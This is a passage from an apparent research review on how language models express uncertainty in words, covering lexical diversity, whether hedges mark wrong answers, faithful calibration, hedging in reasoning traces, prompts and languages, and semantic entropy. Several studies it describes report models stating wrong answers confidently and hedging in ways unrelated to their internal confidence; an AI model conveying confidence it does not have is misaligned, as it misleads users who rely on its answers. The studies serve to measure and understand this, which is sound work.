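The MATTR scores seem to be the number of different words per window, in which case 42.99 corresponds to a ratio of 0.86 and 38.49 to 0.77. Dispersion counts how often a word recurs within 20 words of its last use, relative to the length of the text, so the models' lower score means they repeated words less at close range. Kendro and colleagues also measured how evenly the words were used and how many shared a meaning. They concluded that the models' essays were more diverse on all six measures, though the differences in evenness and shared meaning were only about 0.01 each.

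The language models here used a more varied vocabulary than people, at least within single essays. Some of the gap may be due to the people's incentives. They received a flat fee for writing at least 250 words, and their average of 273 suggests that most stopped soon after reaching the minimum. Kendro and colleagues note that some earlier studies found less diversity in ChatGPT's writing than in people's, especially with older models.

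Two standard measures of vocabulary diversity can give opposite results. GPT-3.5 used an average of 213 different words in essays averaging 468 words, a type-token ratio of 0.46. The averages for people give a ratio of 0.48, so GPT-3.5 was slightly less diverse by this measure. By MATTR it was more diverse, with 41.28 against 38.49. The results conflict because GPT-3.5's essays were 70% longer and had more room for repetition.

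The measures also conflict when GPT-4 is compared with GPT-4.5. The newer model used fewer different words per essay (207 against 263), but its essays were about a third shorter and its MATTR was higher (44.18 against 41.52). Someone who counted only the different words could report that its vocabulary had narrowed. Readers can't assess a claim that a new release has become "less diverse" without knowing the measure used and the lengths of the texts.

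All six measures apply to one essay at a time, so they don't capture response diversity. Levels of vocabulary variety were more similar among each model's essays (the standard deviation of MATTR was between 0.57 and 0.81) than among the essays of each group of people (1.57 to 2.09), but two essays with the same MATTR need not share a single sentence. Testing whether the essays resembled one another would require comparing them directly, for example with self-BLEU.

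Hedging and vocabulary measures can also affect each other directly. Suppose an answer has 200 words, 120 of them different, for a type-token ratio of 0.60. If the model adds "I think" to the start of ten sentences, and neither word occurs elsewhere in the answer, the text grows to 220 words, 122 of them different, and the ratio falls to 0.55. A later version of the model that drops the phrase would hedge less and score higher on lexical diversity, purely because stock hedges are repetitive. Anyone who expects both hedging and lexical diversity to decline as a model becomes overconfident should therefore also compute the vocabulary measures with the hedges removed.

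## Tests against known answers: do hedges mark errors?

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models hedge their wrong answers. They looked at hedges that models wrote without being asked how sure they were, which are the kind ordinary users see.

### Five models and 142 questions

There were 78 general-knowledge questions and 64 harder ones, all taken from existing tests. The harder ones came mostly from clinical medicine and TruthfulQA, a collection designed to trigger common misconceptions. Each question had a complete version and an underspecified version, which left out the person or thing the question was about but kept the same correct answer. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered both versions, giving 1,420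 answers. Sadi and colleagues registered their hypotheses before scoring any of them.

Two of the researchers then marked each answer as right, wrong or an abstention (a refusal or a request for clarification) and sorted its wording into three levels. Answers with "I think" or "might" counted as hedged, and those with "definitely" counted as assertive. The rest counted as "qualified", including both plain statements and answers with "likely" or "generally", so the study's unhedged answers include some with weak hedges.

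The models answered almost every complete question and got 39.1% of those answers wrong. When the question was underspecified, they asked for clarification 33.7% of the time and otherwise guessed, with 52.0% of the guesses wrong. Leaving out abstentions, the published percentages imply these counts:

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 200 |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 969 |
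| Total | 518 | 651 | 1,169 |

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The three-level hedging code separated wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56.

To see what a reader learns from a hedge, start with the odds that an answer is wrong, which are 518 to 651, or a probability of 44%. Hedges were 2.2 times as common on wrong answers as on right ones, so seeing a hedge multiplies the odds by 2.2:

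$$\frac{518}{651} \times \frac{0.247}{0.111} \approx 1.77,$$

which is a probability of 64%. Seeing no hedge multiplies the odds by 0.753/0.889, or 0.85, and the probability only falls from 44% to 40.2%. A hedge is thus a fairly useful warning, but its absence is hardly any reassurance. (Sadi and colleagues give an odds ratio of 2.45. That figure compares wrong answers directly with right ones and allows for differences between questions and between models.)

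The models left 75% of their errors unhedged, partly because they hedged too rarely. With 200 hedges and 518 errors, 61% of the errors would have gone unhedged even if every hedge had fallen on a wrong answer. If the hedges had fallen at random, 83% would have. The actual result is about a third of the way from random placement to the best possible.

The models' wording also didn't reveal when they were guessing. If a question asks for a chief's tribe without making clear which chief it means, a model has to pick one to answer. Yet only 27 of the 471 answers to underspecified questions mentioned an assumption or the missing context. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They hedged 16.4% of their right answers to underspecified questions, twice the 8.2% for complete ones.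 If anything, hedges separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well when information was missing.

Models with similar error rates also differed widely in how much they hedged. On complete questions, 38.6% of Gemma 4 31B's answers and 40.0% of gpt-oss-120b's were wrong, but their unhedged error shares over both versions were 60.8% and 80.0%. Gemma may also have hedged more of its right answers, so its hedges weren't necessarily better at marking errors.

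### How far to trust these figures

Some of the settings may have reduced hedging. The system prompt told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", and hedges add words. Sadi and colleagues also set the sampling temperature to 0, so each question got only the model's most likely wording, and turned reasoning off or down to its lowest level. They tested no closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude.

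The coding of hedges is a bigger worry. The two raters at first agreed only moderately on the wording of the answers they both scored (kappa = 0.498). After rereading the definitions and scoring the wording again, they agreed on all 359 answers. Such a jump suggests that they had settled on a stricter rule, which other readers might not share.

The two raters agreed closely but made some of the same mistakes. Both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and a later audit reclassified 247 replies as abstentions. Some of these replies contained phrases like "I'm not sure which team you're referring to". Counting them as hedged errors would have made the models seem better at flagging their mistakes than they were.

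Another 14 questions referred to answer options that the models never saw. Based on the published rates, these questions account for about 56 of the 273 wrong answers to complete questions. Removing them lowers the error rate on complete questions to 34.1% and could raise or lower the unhedged error share.

### Hedges that a prompt asks for

Preference training tends to discourage hedges, so models may be able to place hedges better than their ordinary answers suggest. The most favourable evidence comes from *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025). The study prompted 80 models to express uncertainty both in words and as a number while answering difficult multiple-choice questions, and an LLM judge converted the words into a score. Averaged over the models, these scores did roughly 10% better on both ECE and AUROC than the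 better of the two alternatives, token probabilities and the models' own numbers.

The AUROC advantage is partly an artefact. Small models often ignored the instructions or expressed no uncertainty, and the judge tended to score such answers as highly uncertain. Many of these answers were also wrong, so this scoring raised the AUROC for reasons unrelated to hedging. Tao, Dong and colleagues also caution that they checked the judge only in a small experiment.

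In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge with a table of 115 phrases and the average probability that people attach to each. They asked models to include such phrases in their answers. The resulting scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance in 7 of 8 combinations of model and question set. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.41, so GPT-4o's wording tended to be more doubtful when it was right than when it was wrong.

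They then fitted a separate value for each phrase to each model's record of right and wrong answers. This raised GPT-4o's AUROC on the mathematics problems to about 0.6. In six other combinations the fitted values scored between 0.57 and 0.72, and in five of those they beat two measures based on the token probabilities of a single answer. So hedges can contain information that people miss when they interpret them in the usual way. On science questions, for instance, the fitted value of "very likely" for GPT-4o was 0.36, whereas people give the phrase 0.85. But fitting these values requires questions with known answers, so it can't replace a direct test of calibration. It also doesn't establish that a phrase matches a steady level of internal confidence, a question that *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) examines.

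### Comparing wording with internal confidence

A model may leave an error unhedged because its internal confidence was high, or because its internal confidence was low but its wording did not show it. Sadi and colleagues planned to ask each question repeatedly, which could have helped separate these cases, but they did not run that part of the study. Tests of faithful calibration are meant to separate them by comparing a model's wording with its internal confidence instead of with the correct answer.

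Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, set the pattern for these tests. For an answer with $n$ assertions they defined

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|D_i - C_i|.$$

Here $D_i$ is decisiveness, the score an LLM judge gives the assertion's wording. To find $C_i$, the internal confidence, they sampled 20 more answers to the same question and took the share that did not contradict the assertion. Readers rated the earlier example, "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021", at 55 out of 100. If 11 of the 20 new answers are compatible with that date, the sentence scores 1. If 19 are, it scores 0.6, because the model hedged an answer it gives almost every time.

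A simple average of these scores would reward a model for sounding certain if it was internally confident on most questions. Yona and colleagues therefore sorted the answers into ten bins by internal confidence and gave each bin equal weight. A model that always sounds certain then scores about 0.5. Its faithfulness on each answer equals its internal confidence in that answer, and the bins cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly.

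Under the ordinary prompt, the Gemini and GPT models of early 2024 scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions and never hedged, even when their sampled answers disagreed. Prompts that asked for hedges raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on one set and GPT-4's to 0.63, but every other combination of model and question set stayed below 0.6. With these prompts, the models often hedged answers they gave consistently and left many answers they were unsure of unhedged.

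### Hedges in reasoning traces

Many recent models write a long reasoning trace before their final answer. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of these traces matches internal confidence. They used seven models and up to 1,000 questions from each of five datasets. They split every trace into steps at blank lines, had an LLM judge score how decisive each step sounded, and estimated internal confidence in three ways.

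| Estimate of internal confidence | What it uses | Rank correlation with decisiveness, by step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | Probabilities of the five likeliest next tokens | 0.445 |
| Recurrent Confidence Chain | Token probabilities and the model's internal states, with confidence carried over from earlier steps | 0.210 |
| Resampling | Share of ten new continuations, from the same point in the trace, that are consistent with the step | 0.163 |

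All three correlations are positive, so the wording contains some information about internal confidence, but how much depends heavily on how that confidence is estimated. DeepConf may have the highest correlation partly because it uses the probabilities of the same words that make a step sound sure or unsure.

Gani and colleagues also computed a faithfulness score. For the two reasoning models they studied most closely, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, it averaged 0.73 to 0.78 with the first two estimates and about 0.67 with resampling. These scores can't be compared with the lower scores from 2024, because the newer score covers only the range of confidence that a model uses. A model whose internal confidence was spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9 would score about 0.93 if it always sounded 0.75 certain, even though its wording never changed with its confidence.

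The scale of DeepConf is also somewhat arbitrary:

$$C = \min\Bigl(1,\ -\frac{1}{8k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_j\Bigr), \qquad k=5,$$

where $P_j$ is the probability of the $j$-th likeliest token. Gani and colleagues chose the 8 to suit the range of values they observed. If the likeliest token has a probability of 0.96 and the next four have 0.01 each, $C$ is only 0.46. Since faithfulness is a gap between two levels, another divisor would give another score. The rank correlations largely avoid this problem and are the safer guide.

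Comparing decisiveness with accuracy shows how misleading hedging can be across different kinds of questions.

| | DeepSeek-R1-8B: accuracy | Decisiveness | QwQ-32B: accuracy | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 63% | 0.83 | 87% | 0.75 |
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 76% | 0.67 | 82% | 0.62 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 64% | 0.67 | 65% | 0.54 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 40% | 0.74 | 47% | 0.68 |
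| HLE (expert questions) | 6% | 0.68 | 11% | 0.55 |

Both models wrote more decisively on SuperGPQA, where they got fewer than half the answers right, than on LegalBench, where they got more than three quarters right. We can't infer overconfidence from this gap between decisiveness and accuracy, because a reasoning trace can confidently state many sound steps and still end in a wrong answer.

Training can change the wording of traces far more than it changes internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary chat models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on long traces from DeepSeek-R1. On SuperGPQA, the Llama model's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while both estimates of its internal confidence rose slightly. The Qwen model's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while one estimate of its confidence rose slightly and the other fell from 0.91 to 0.82. The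 fine-tuned models had learned to write with hesitation and self-correction, so anyone counting hedges would have greatly overestimated their loss of confidence.

Prompting reasoning models to hedge hardly changed their average faithfulness by any of the three estimates. Gani and colleagues used instructions from *MetaFaith* (2025) that had improved faithful calibration in models without reasoning training. The instructions describe the model as precisely aware of its own uncertainty and list phrases to use, such as "almost certain" for 0.92. The decisiveness of QwQ-32B changed by less than 0.02 on every set of questions. But a prompt about hedging can change a model's answers more than its hedges. When the researchers combined these instructions with a request to express confidence, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-8B on AIME rose from 63% to 77%.

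### Traces and final answers

Hedges in the trace might reveal more than hedges in the final answer, because a model can work through its doubts and then state only the conclusion. Gani and colleagues scored only the traces, so their results can't show whether this is true, but the trace and the answer do differ in one of their examples. QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence overruled an earlier legal holding. Its trace included "I'm uncertain" and "Wait, but maybe", while its final answer was no, explained without hesitation. That answer was right, so a reader who relied on the trace would have doubted it needlessly.

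Other studies link doubt in traces to errors, though not in every task. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares right and wrong traces while controlling for length. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, wrong traces had about 0.4 more hedges per 1,000 characters. On a second task, the estimated difference was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out the opposite. Vocabulary was even less consistent, as the type-token ratio was slightly higher in wrong traces on H-ARC but higher in right traces on the second task.

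*Know When to Stop* (2026) found that accuracy drops sharply as traces get longer. Long traces also have more room for hedges, so controlling for length matters. The study counts phrases such as "wait, no" as hedges, but a model may write them while correcting a mistake. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) selects phrases for each model by how well their frequency predicts whether the answer is right, instead of using a fixed list. It groups "I believe" and "I think this is the answer" with "no doubt" and "perfect", whereas an ordinary word list would count the first two as hedges. Researchers would have to score the trace and the final answer in the same responses to find out whether the trace is more informative.

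### What hedges are worth

The case for using hedges is partly practical. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that confidence expressed in words is simple to obtain and takes little computation. It requires only one answer and no access to the model's internals. The cloud service that Sadi and colleagues used returned no token probabilities, so wording was the only signal available from a single answer.

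The association with error is also strong enough to help in choosing which answers to check first. Checking 200 randomly chosen answers out of the 1,169 in that study would find about 89 errors, while checking the 200 hedged answers would find 128. But the other 390 errors are in answers without hedges, so hedges are close to useless for deciding which answers to trust.

The same figures suggest that a change in how often models hedge would be weak evidence about their calibration. If the five models had stopped hedging, the error rate among their unhedged answers would have risen only from 40% to 44%. If they had made half as many errors but still hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, their hedging rate would have fallen only from 17% to 14%. With no errors, it would still have been 11%. A fall to 5% would therefore mean that the models had changed when they hedge, whether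 or not their accuracy had also changed.

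## Tests across topics, prompts and languages: does a hedge keep its meaning?

Sadi and colleagues found a hedging rate of 17%, with an AUROC of 0.56, using one set of English questions and one system prompt. Hedging rates from different tests are comparable only if a hedge expresses roughly the same amount of doubt in each. Several studies have checked this by changing the subject, prompt or language and seeing whether the same words still accompany the same confidence or accuracy.

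### Internal confidence behind each marker

The values that Duan and colleagues fitted to phrases suggested that models may hedge on a scale of their own, which readers could learn if each phrase always stood for the same level of confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for such a scale. For each marker they computed the marker internal confidence (MIC), the average internal confidence of the sentences in which a model uses it:

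$$\text{MIC}_E = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,\text{containing}\,E}\text{conf}(s),$$

where $S$ is the number of sentences $s$ that contain the marker $E$. They estimated $\text{conf}(s)$ from 20 more answers to the same question, much as Yona and colleagues did, but gave half credit to an answer that neither agrees with the sentence nor contradicts it.

Suppose a model writes "likely" in three sentences. Of the 20 extra answers, 2 contradict the first sentence, 6 the second and 10 the third, while the rest agree. The sentences have confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, so the MIC of "likely" is 0.7. Using 0.7 to predict each sentence's confidence gives an average error of 0.13, because confidence varies even among sentences with the same marker. If the "likely" sentences on another set of questions have confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, the average error of the same prediction rises to 0.2.

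Liu and Cohan measured this error for 13 models on 11 datasets. When the MICs came from other questions in the same dataset, the average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When they came from a different dataset, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, while that of Qwen3-32B rose only from 0.11 to 0.13. Yet even for Qwen3-32B the same word could accompany very different levels of confidence:

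| MIC for Qwen3-32B | PopQA (facts about people and works) | HaluEval (spotting invented claims) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Internal confidence was higher for "possibly" on a science exam than for "probably" on PopQA. Within each of the 11 datasets, though, "possibly" had a lower MIC than "probably", as their meanings suggest, by 0.03 to 0.43.

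Liu and Cohan's system prompt told the models to convey their uncertainty by hedging, with at most one marker per sentence, and they discarded sentences that had more. The limit probably mattered little, since three models tested without it still averaged only slightly more than one marker per sentence. But models use far fewer markers when they aren't prompted to hedge, so the MICs may not apply to the hedges that ordinary users see.

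### A narrow band and an unstable order

On any one dataset, a model's MICs tend to be close together. Their standard deviation divided by their mean averaged between 0.08 and 0.29, depending on the model. Liu and Cohan conclude that models barely distinguish their markers by internal confidence. They point out that the confidences of individual sentences usually ranged from 0 to 1, so the models had different levels of confidence to express.

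A wide range is weak evidence of that, because a few outliers can produce it. On SciQ, Qwen3-32B's "likely" sentences had an average confidence of 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If a model answers nearly every question consistently, all its markers will have MICs near 1, however carefully it hedges. On HaluEval, where the same model was less consistent, the MICs were much more spread out, so some of the narrowness comes from easy questions.

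Liu and Cohan also ranked each model's markers by MIC and compared the rankings between datasets. They counted the absence of any marker as a marker of its own, "no hedge". Without it, the rankings were less stable for 11 of the 13 models. The average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5, and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini-3-Flash.

One fixed item can have this much influence because each ranking is short. If two datasets share three hedges and the order on each is random, the expected rank correlation is 0. Adding "no hedge" at the top of both rankings raises it to 0.6, although the order of the hedges is still random. Plain sentences don't always rank first. On SciQ, GPT-5's had an MIC of 0.74, against 0.81 for "most likely". The correlation of 0.27 is compatible with the orderly table above because the table shows only a few common words of clearly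 different strength. Many other markers probably have such similar MICs that small changes reorder them.

The estimate of internal confidence measures how consistently a model gives the same answer across samples. A model can repeat a guess every time and still be right to call it uncertain, so a high estimate doesn't prove that a hedge is misplaced. On PopQA, Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" whether Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, and the sentence received a confidence of 1.00.

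### Accuracy behind each marker

Accuracy avoids that problem but requires known answers. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) defined a marker's confidence as the share of answers containing it that were right. They then used these values to predict accuracy on new questions, with seven models of the GPT-4o generation and seven datasets that included school mathematics, medicine and law.

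The markers' average ECE was 8.2% on new questions from the same dataset and 17.7% on questions from a different dataset. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence as a number, the ECE was 16.6%. The record of a model's markers was therefore a better guide than its stated numbers on a familiar kind of question, but slightly worse on an unfamiliar one. The rank correlation of markers between datasets averaged only 0.21. More accurate models had more stable markers, although seven models are too few to establish a trend.

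Both these errors and the MIC errors roughly double on average when the dataset changes, though their sizes are not comparable because ECE averages over groups of answers before taking the gap. In both studies, a marker's value tended to rise and fall with the model's accuracy on the dataset. Liu, Zong and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.76, and Liu and Cohan found correlations above 0.6 for seven of their 13 models.

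Difficulty alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a model always hedges 24.7% of its wrong answers and 11.1% of its right ones, the rates Sadi and colleagues found. On a test where it gets 44% of the answers wrong, 36% of its hedged answers are right. On an easier test where it gets 10% wrong, 80% of its hedged answers are right. The hedge separates right answers from wrong ones equally well on both tests, but applying the first test's figure to the second would underestimate the accuracy of hedged answers by 44 points.

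A speaker who used "likely" to mean 70% would say it less often on an easier test, but would still be right 70% of the time when saying it. The two marker studies show that models don't have a fixed scale of this kind. The studies don't establish how much worse hedges get at separating right answers from wrong ones when the subject changes.

### Forceful and inviting prompts

Changing the prompt leaves the questions, and therefore their difficulty, the same. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), an experiment posted by a high-school student on the forum LessWrong, tested three small commercial models on 50 factual questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and 50 matters of opinion, such as whether remote work is better than office work. Each model answered every question three times, once with the question alone, once with an invitation to "share any caveats or nuances", and once with the demand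 "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o-mini scored the hedging in all 900 answers from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive).

| Average hedging score | Inviting | Neutral | Demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Matters of opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini, all questions | 1.26 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, all questions | 1.99 | 0.89 | 0.26 |
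| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all questions | 1.53 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The post's results deserve some trust. It gives the exact prompts, and all three models moved in the same direction. The judge matched a human rater exactly on only 67% of 100 sampled answers, but it was within one point on 92%, and random errors of that size could not produce a difference of nearly two points between averages of 150 answers. But this is the student's first paper, and it uses only one answer per model, question and wording, so the exact scores are less trustworthy than the direction.

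The post attributes the effect to how imperative the prompt was, but the demanding version also forbids qualifiers and the inviting version asks for them. The models may have just followed those instructions, and a brusque prompt with no mention of caveats might have had a much smaller effect. The student didn't measure accuracy either. Still, a model is unlikely to become surer of who wrote *Hamlet* because the user asks for a straight answer. Some hedges didn't express doubt about facts. For example, under the inviting wording, all three models scored 3 on the number of continents, which depends on how one counts them.

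A prompt can also make a model's hedges less informative about its internal confidence. Liu and Cohan repeated their tests on four models with a prompt that described the model as having excellent awareness of its own uncertainty. The relative spread of the MICs narrowed in all four, falling from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the hedges distinguished levels of confidence less clearly. The error within a dataset also rose slightly.

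### The same numbers in six settings

A model may hedge differently on floods and on restaurants because its confidence differs or because it chooses different words for the same confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) isolated word choice from confidence by giving models the probabilities. Each prompt contained 100 simulated estimates of an event's probability, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, and asked for one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". A second list of seven phrases described how uncertain the estimate was. The researchers presented the same simulated forecasts as predictions about floods, cancer, drug reactions, bets, restaurants or the northern lights.

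Their calibration score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher numbers, with a penalty for phrases it never uses. On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, Qwen3-32B 0.78 and a small DeepSeek-R1 model 0.18. The setting shifted most models' scores, but neither the stakes nor the number of people affected had a consistent effect. GPT-5.4's choices hardly depended on the setting and were close to reference values from experts, with an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.24 to 0.41 for seven of the other models.

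No model described the uncertainty of an estimate well. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and, like the others, kept to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". Its score rose to 0.57 when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared the phrases with the estimates' variance instead of their sample size, so the result depends partly on how one defines uncertainty.

Phrasing may explain part of the effect of the setting, because each setting had its own opening sentences, some of which gave the model a role, such as a doctor or a gambler. The models also had to choose from a list, which is far from natural hedging. Still, GPT-5.4 can match words to a probability it has been given, and it does so consistently across topics. If GPT-5 can do the same, the shifting confidence behind its markers may come less from its vocabulary than from how it judges its own answers. This is only a conjecture, because nobody has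 run both tests on the same model. The small models clearly have trouble choosing words too, since telling them the most likely value outright didn't improve their scores.

### Social roles and school subjects

Human speakers hedge more towards superiors, and models do something similar. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while assigning roles to the model and the user. For example, the model played an employee trying to impress a boss, or a suspect trying to dispel an interrogator's suspicion. In the neutral version, most models expressed uncertainty in words or in numbers, but not both, or didn't express it at all. When playing a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both forms.

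To see whether the wording matched the truth, the researchers used Yule's Y. In its standard form,

$$Y = \frac{\sqrt{ad}-\sqrt{bc}}{\sqrt{ad}+\sqrt{bc}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ count the wrong and right answers with a hedge, and $c$ and $d$ count the wrong and right answers with an expression of certainty. Y is 1 if every hedge is on a wrong answer and every expression of certainty is on a right one, 0 if the wording is unrelated to the truth, and −1 if it is exactly the wrong way round. It also has an advantage over marker accuracy. If a model hedges fixed shares of its wrong and right answers and expresses certainty in fixed shares of each, Y stays the same however difficult the questions are.

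Y varied widely between roles, even though the questions were identical. It also varied between subjects when Ulmer and colleagues asked 100 questions from each of several areas of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Across their tests, the models' use of markers ranged from perfect to the opposite of what it should be.

The extremes may come from very few hedges. Suppose a model expresses certainty in 40 right and 10 wrong answers and hedges three others, all wrong. Y is then 1, but it would be 0.48 if one of those three had been right. Such small counts are likely with 100 questions per subject and models that often use no markers, so a moderate difference between two subjects means little without an estimate of its uncertainty.

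Ulmer and colleagues suggest that models learn different hedging habits from different kinds of text. They counted markers in newspapers, books, Reddit comments and scientific papers, and found that the most common ones differed between sources. Markers that were common in these texts also tended to be common in the models' answers (a rank correlation of 0.33 to 0.53), though the researchers couldn't check whether the models had trained on the same texts. If their explanation is right, a medical answer may contain more hedges than a sports answer partly because medical authors hedge more, regardless of how likely the model is to be wrong.

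### Five languages

Language changes hedging even more than subject does. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 MMLU questions in each of five languages. Every prompt included ten example answers, five with expressions of certainty and five with expressions of doubt. Native speakers supplied these expressions. Three raters per language sorted the expressions in GPT-4o's answers into weak ("I think"), moderate ("most likely") and strong ("I am 100% sure").

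| GPT-4o | Accuracy | Markers | Wrong answers among those with strong markers | Readers' reliance on strong markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81% | 4% weak, 42% strong | 11% | 66% |
| French | 76% | 9% weak | 16% | 55% |
| German | 78% | 53% strong | 15% | 62% |
| Japanese | 77% | 59% weak | 15% | 79% |
| Mandarin | 76% | 80% strong | 18% | not tested |

GPT-4o used weak markers about 15 times as often in Japanese as in English, though its accuracy in the two languages differed by only 4 points. In French, it was almost as accurate as in Japanese but used few weak markers. Linguists have found similar differences among human speakers, who hedge more in Japanese and use stronger expressions in German and Mandarin, so the model seems to follow each language's conventions.

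GPT-4o hedged a lot in Japanese, but this didn't make its confident answers more reliable. When it used a strong marker, which expresses near-absolute certainty, it was wrong 15% of the time in Japanese and 11% in English, so it was overconfident in both languages. The Llama models were about equally accurate whichever kind of marker they used.

The raters and example phrases also differed between languages, which may account for some of the difference in results. Agreement among raters was only fair to moderate, with a kappa of 0.45 in English, 0.37 in Japanese and 0.26 in Mandarin. But the raters disagreed mostly about moderate and strong markers and tended to agree on weak ones, so rater disagreement is unlikely to explain the contrast between 4% and 59%. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

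Rathi and colleagues also tested what the markers mean to readers. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese and showed them difficult geography questions, half of which were in English, with the opening of a model's answer. The participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The Japanese speakers relied on answers with markers, including hedged ones, more in Japanese than in English. A hedge in Japanese is therefore both more common and less of a warning. A researcher who translated an English list of hedges, along with its confidence scores, would overstate how much doubt GPT-4o conveys to Japanese readers.

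### Conditions for comparing two hedging rates

To compare two models' hedging rates, researchers therefore have to give both models the same questions in the same language. Matching the general topic isn't enough, because the average also depends on how many of the questions are matters of opinion. With the neutral wording in *Demands Are All You Need*, the average hedging score was 0.83 when half the questions were matters of opinion. If only a tenth had been, the same models would have averaged about 0.22 without hedging any differently on either type of question. When the questions can't be identical, as with records of real conversations, researchers can at least compare rates within each type of question and combine them with the same weights for both models.

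The prompts have to match too, including the system prompt, any role it assigns and any request for brevity or directness. Even a shared prompt may give a misleading comparison, because models react to it differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.73 points higher than GPT-4o-mini under the inviting wording but only 0.09 higher under the neutral one. A comparison should cover several wordings and report how much the gap between the models changes. It also needs the same sampling temperature, reasoning setting and rules for counting hedges.

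Under these conditions, different hedging rates reflect a difference between the models. Showing that the models also differ in calibration requires knowing how many answers each model gets wrong and which answers it hedges, as with models A, B and C.

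## Repeated sampling: does agreement among answers justify confidence?

A change of prompt or language can change how often a model hedges while its accuracy stays almost the same. Repeated sampling avoids that problem by comparing the meaning of the answers, regardless of how confident they sound. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes answers that agree in meaning as "more trustworthy" and recommends checking for this agreement as a "safety gate" for clinical work. But agreement doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten.

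### From ten answers to one number

The best-known measure of agreement is semantic entropy. To compute it, researchers ask a model the same question several times, usually ten, at a temperature above 0. They then put answers with the same meaning into one group and compute the entropy of the groups:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the answers in group $k$. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

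| Ten answers split | Terms of the sum | Semantic entropy | Share of largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5/5 | 0.35 + 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 6/3/1 | 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| Ten different meanings | 10 × 0.23 | 2.30 | 0.1 |

Semantic entropy and simple agreement can rank the same two questions differently. The 6/3/1 split looks more certain than the 5/5 split by simple agreement because its majority is larger, but it has higher entropy because its minority answers are spread over two groups. Entropy also isn't a probability, so a score of 0.69 can't be compared directly with how often the answer is right. Most studies of semantic entropy therefore report AUROC. Testing for overconfidence requires using the share of the largest group or fitting a curve that converts entropy into a probability.

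Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped two answers together if each entailed the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" count as one answer. A language model or a smaller program trained to recognise entailment made these decisions. Their standard version weights each answer by the probability the answering model gave it, but counting the answers in each group worked about as well.

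Across five sets of questions and six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, the measure had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning reached only 0.691, because differences in wording raise it even when the meaning is the same.

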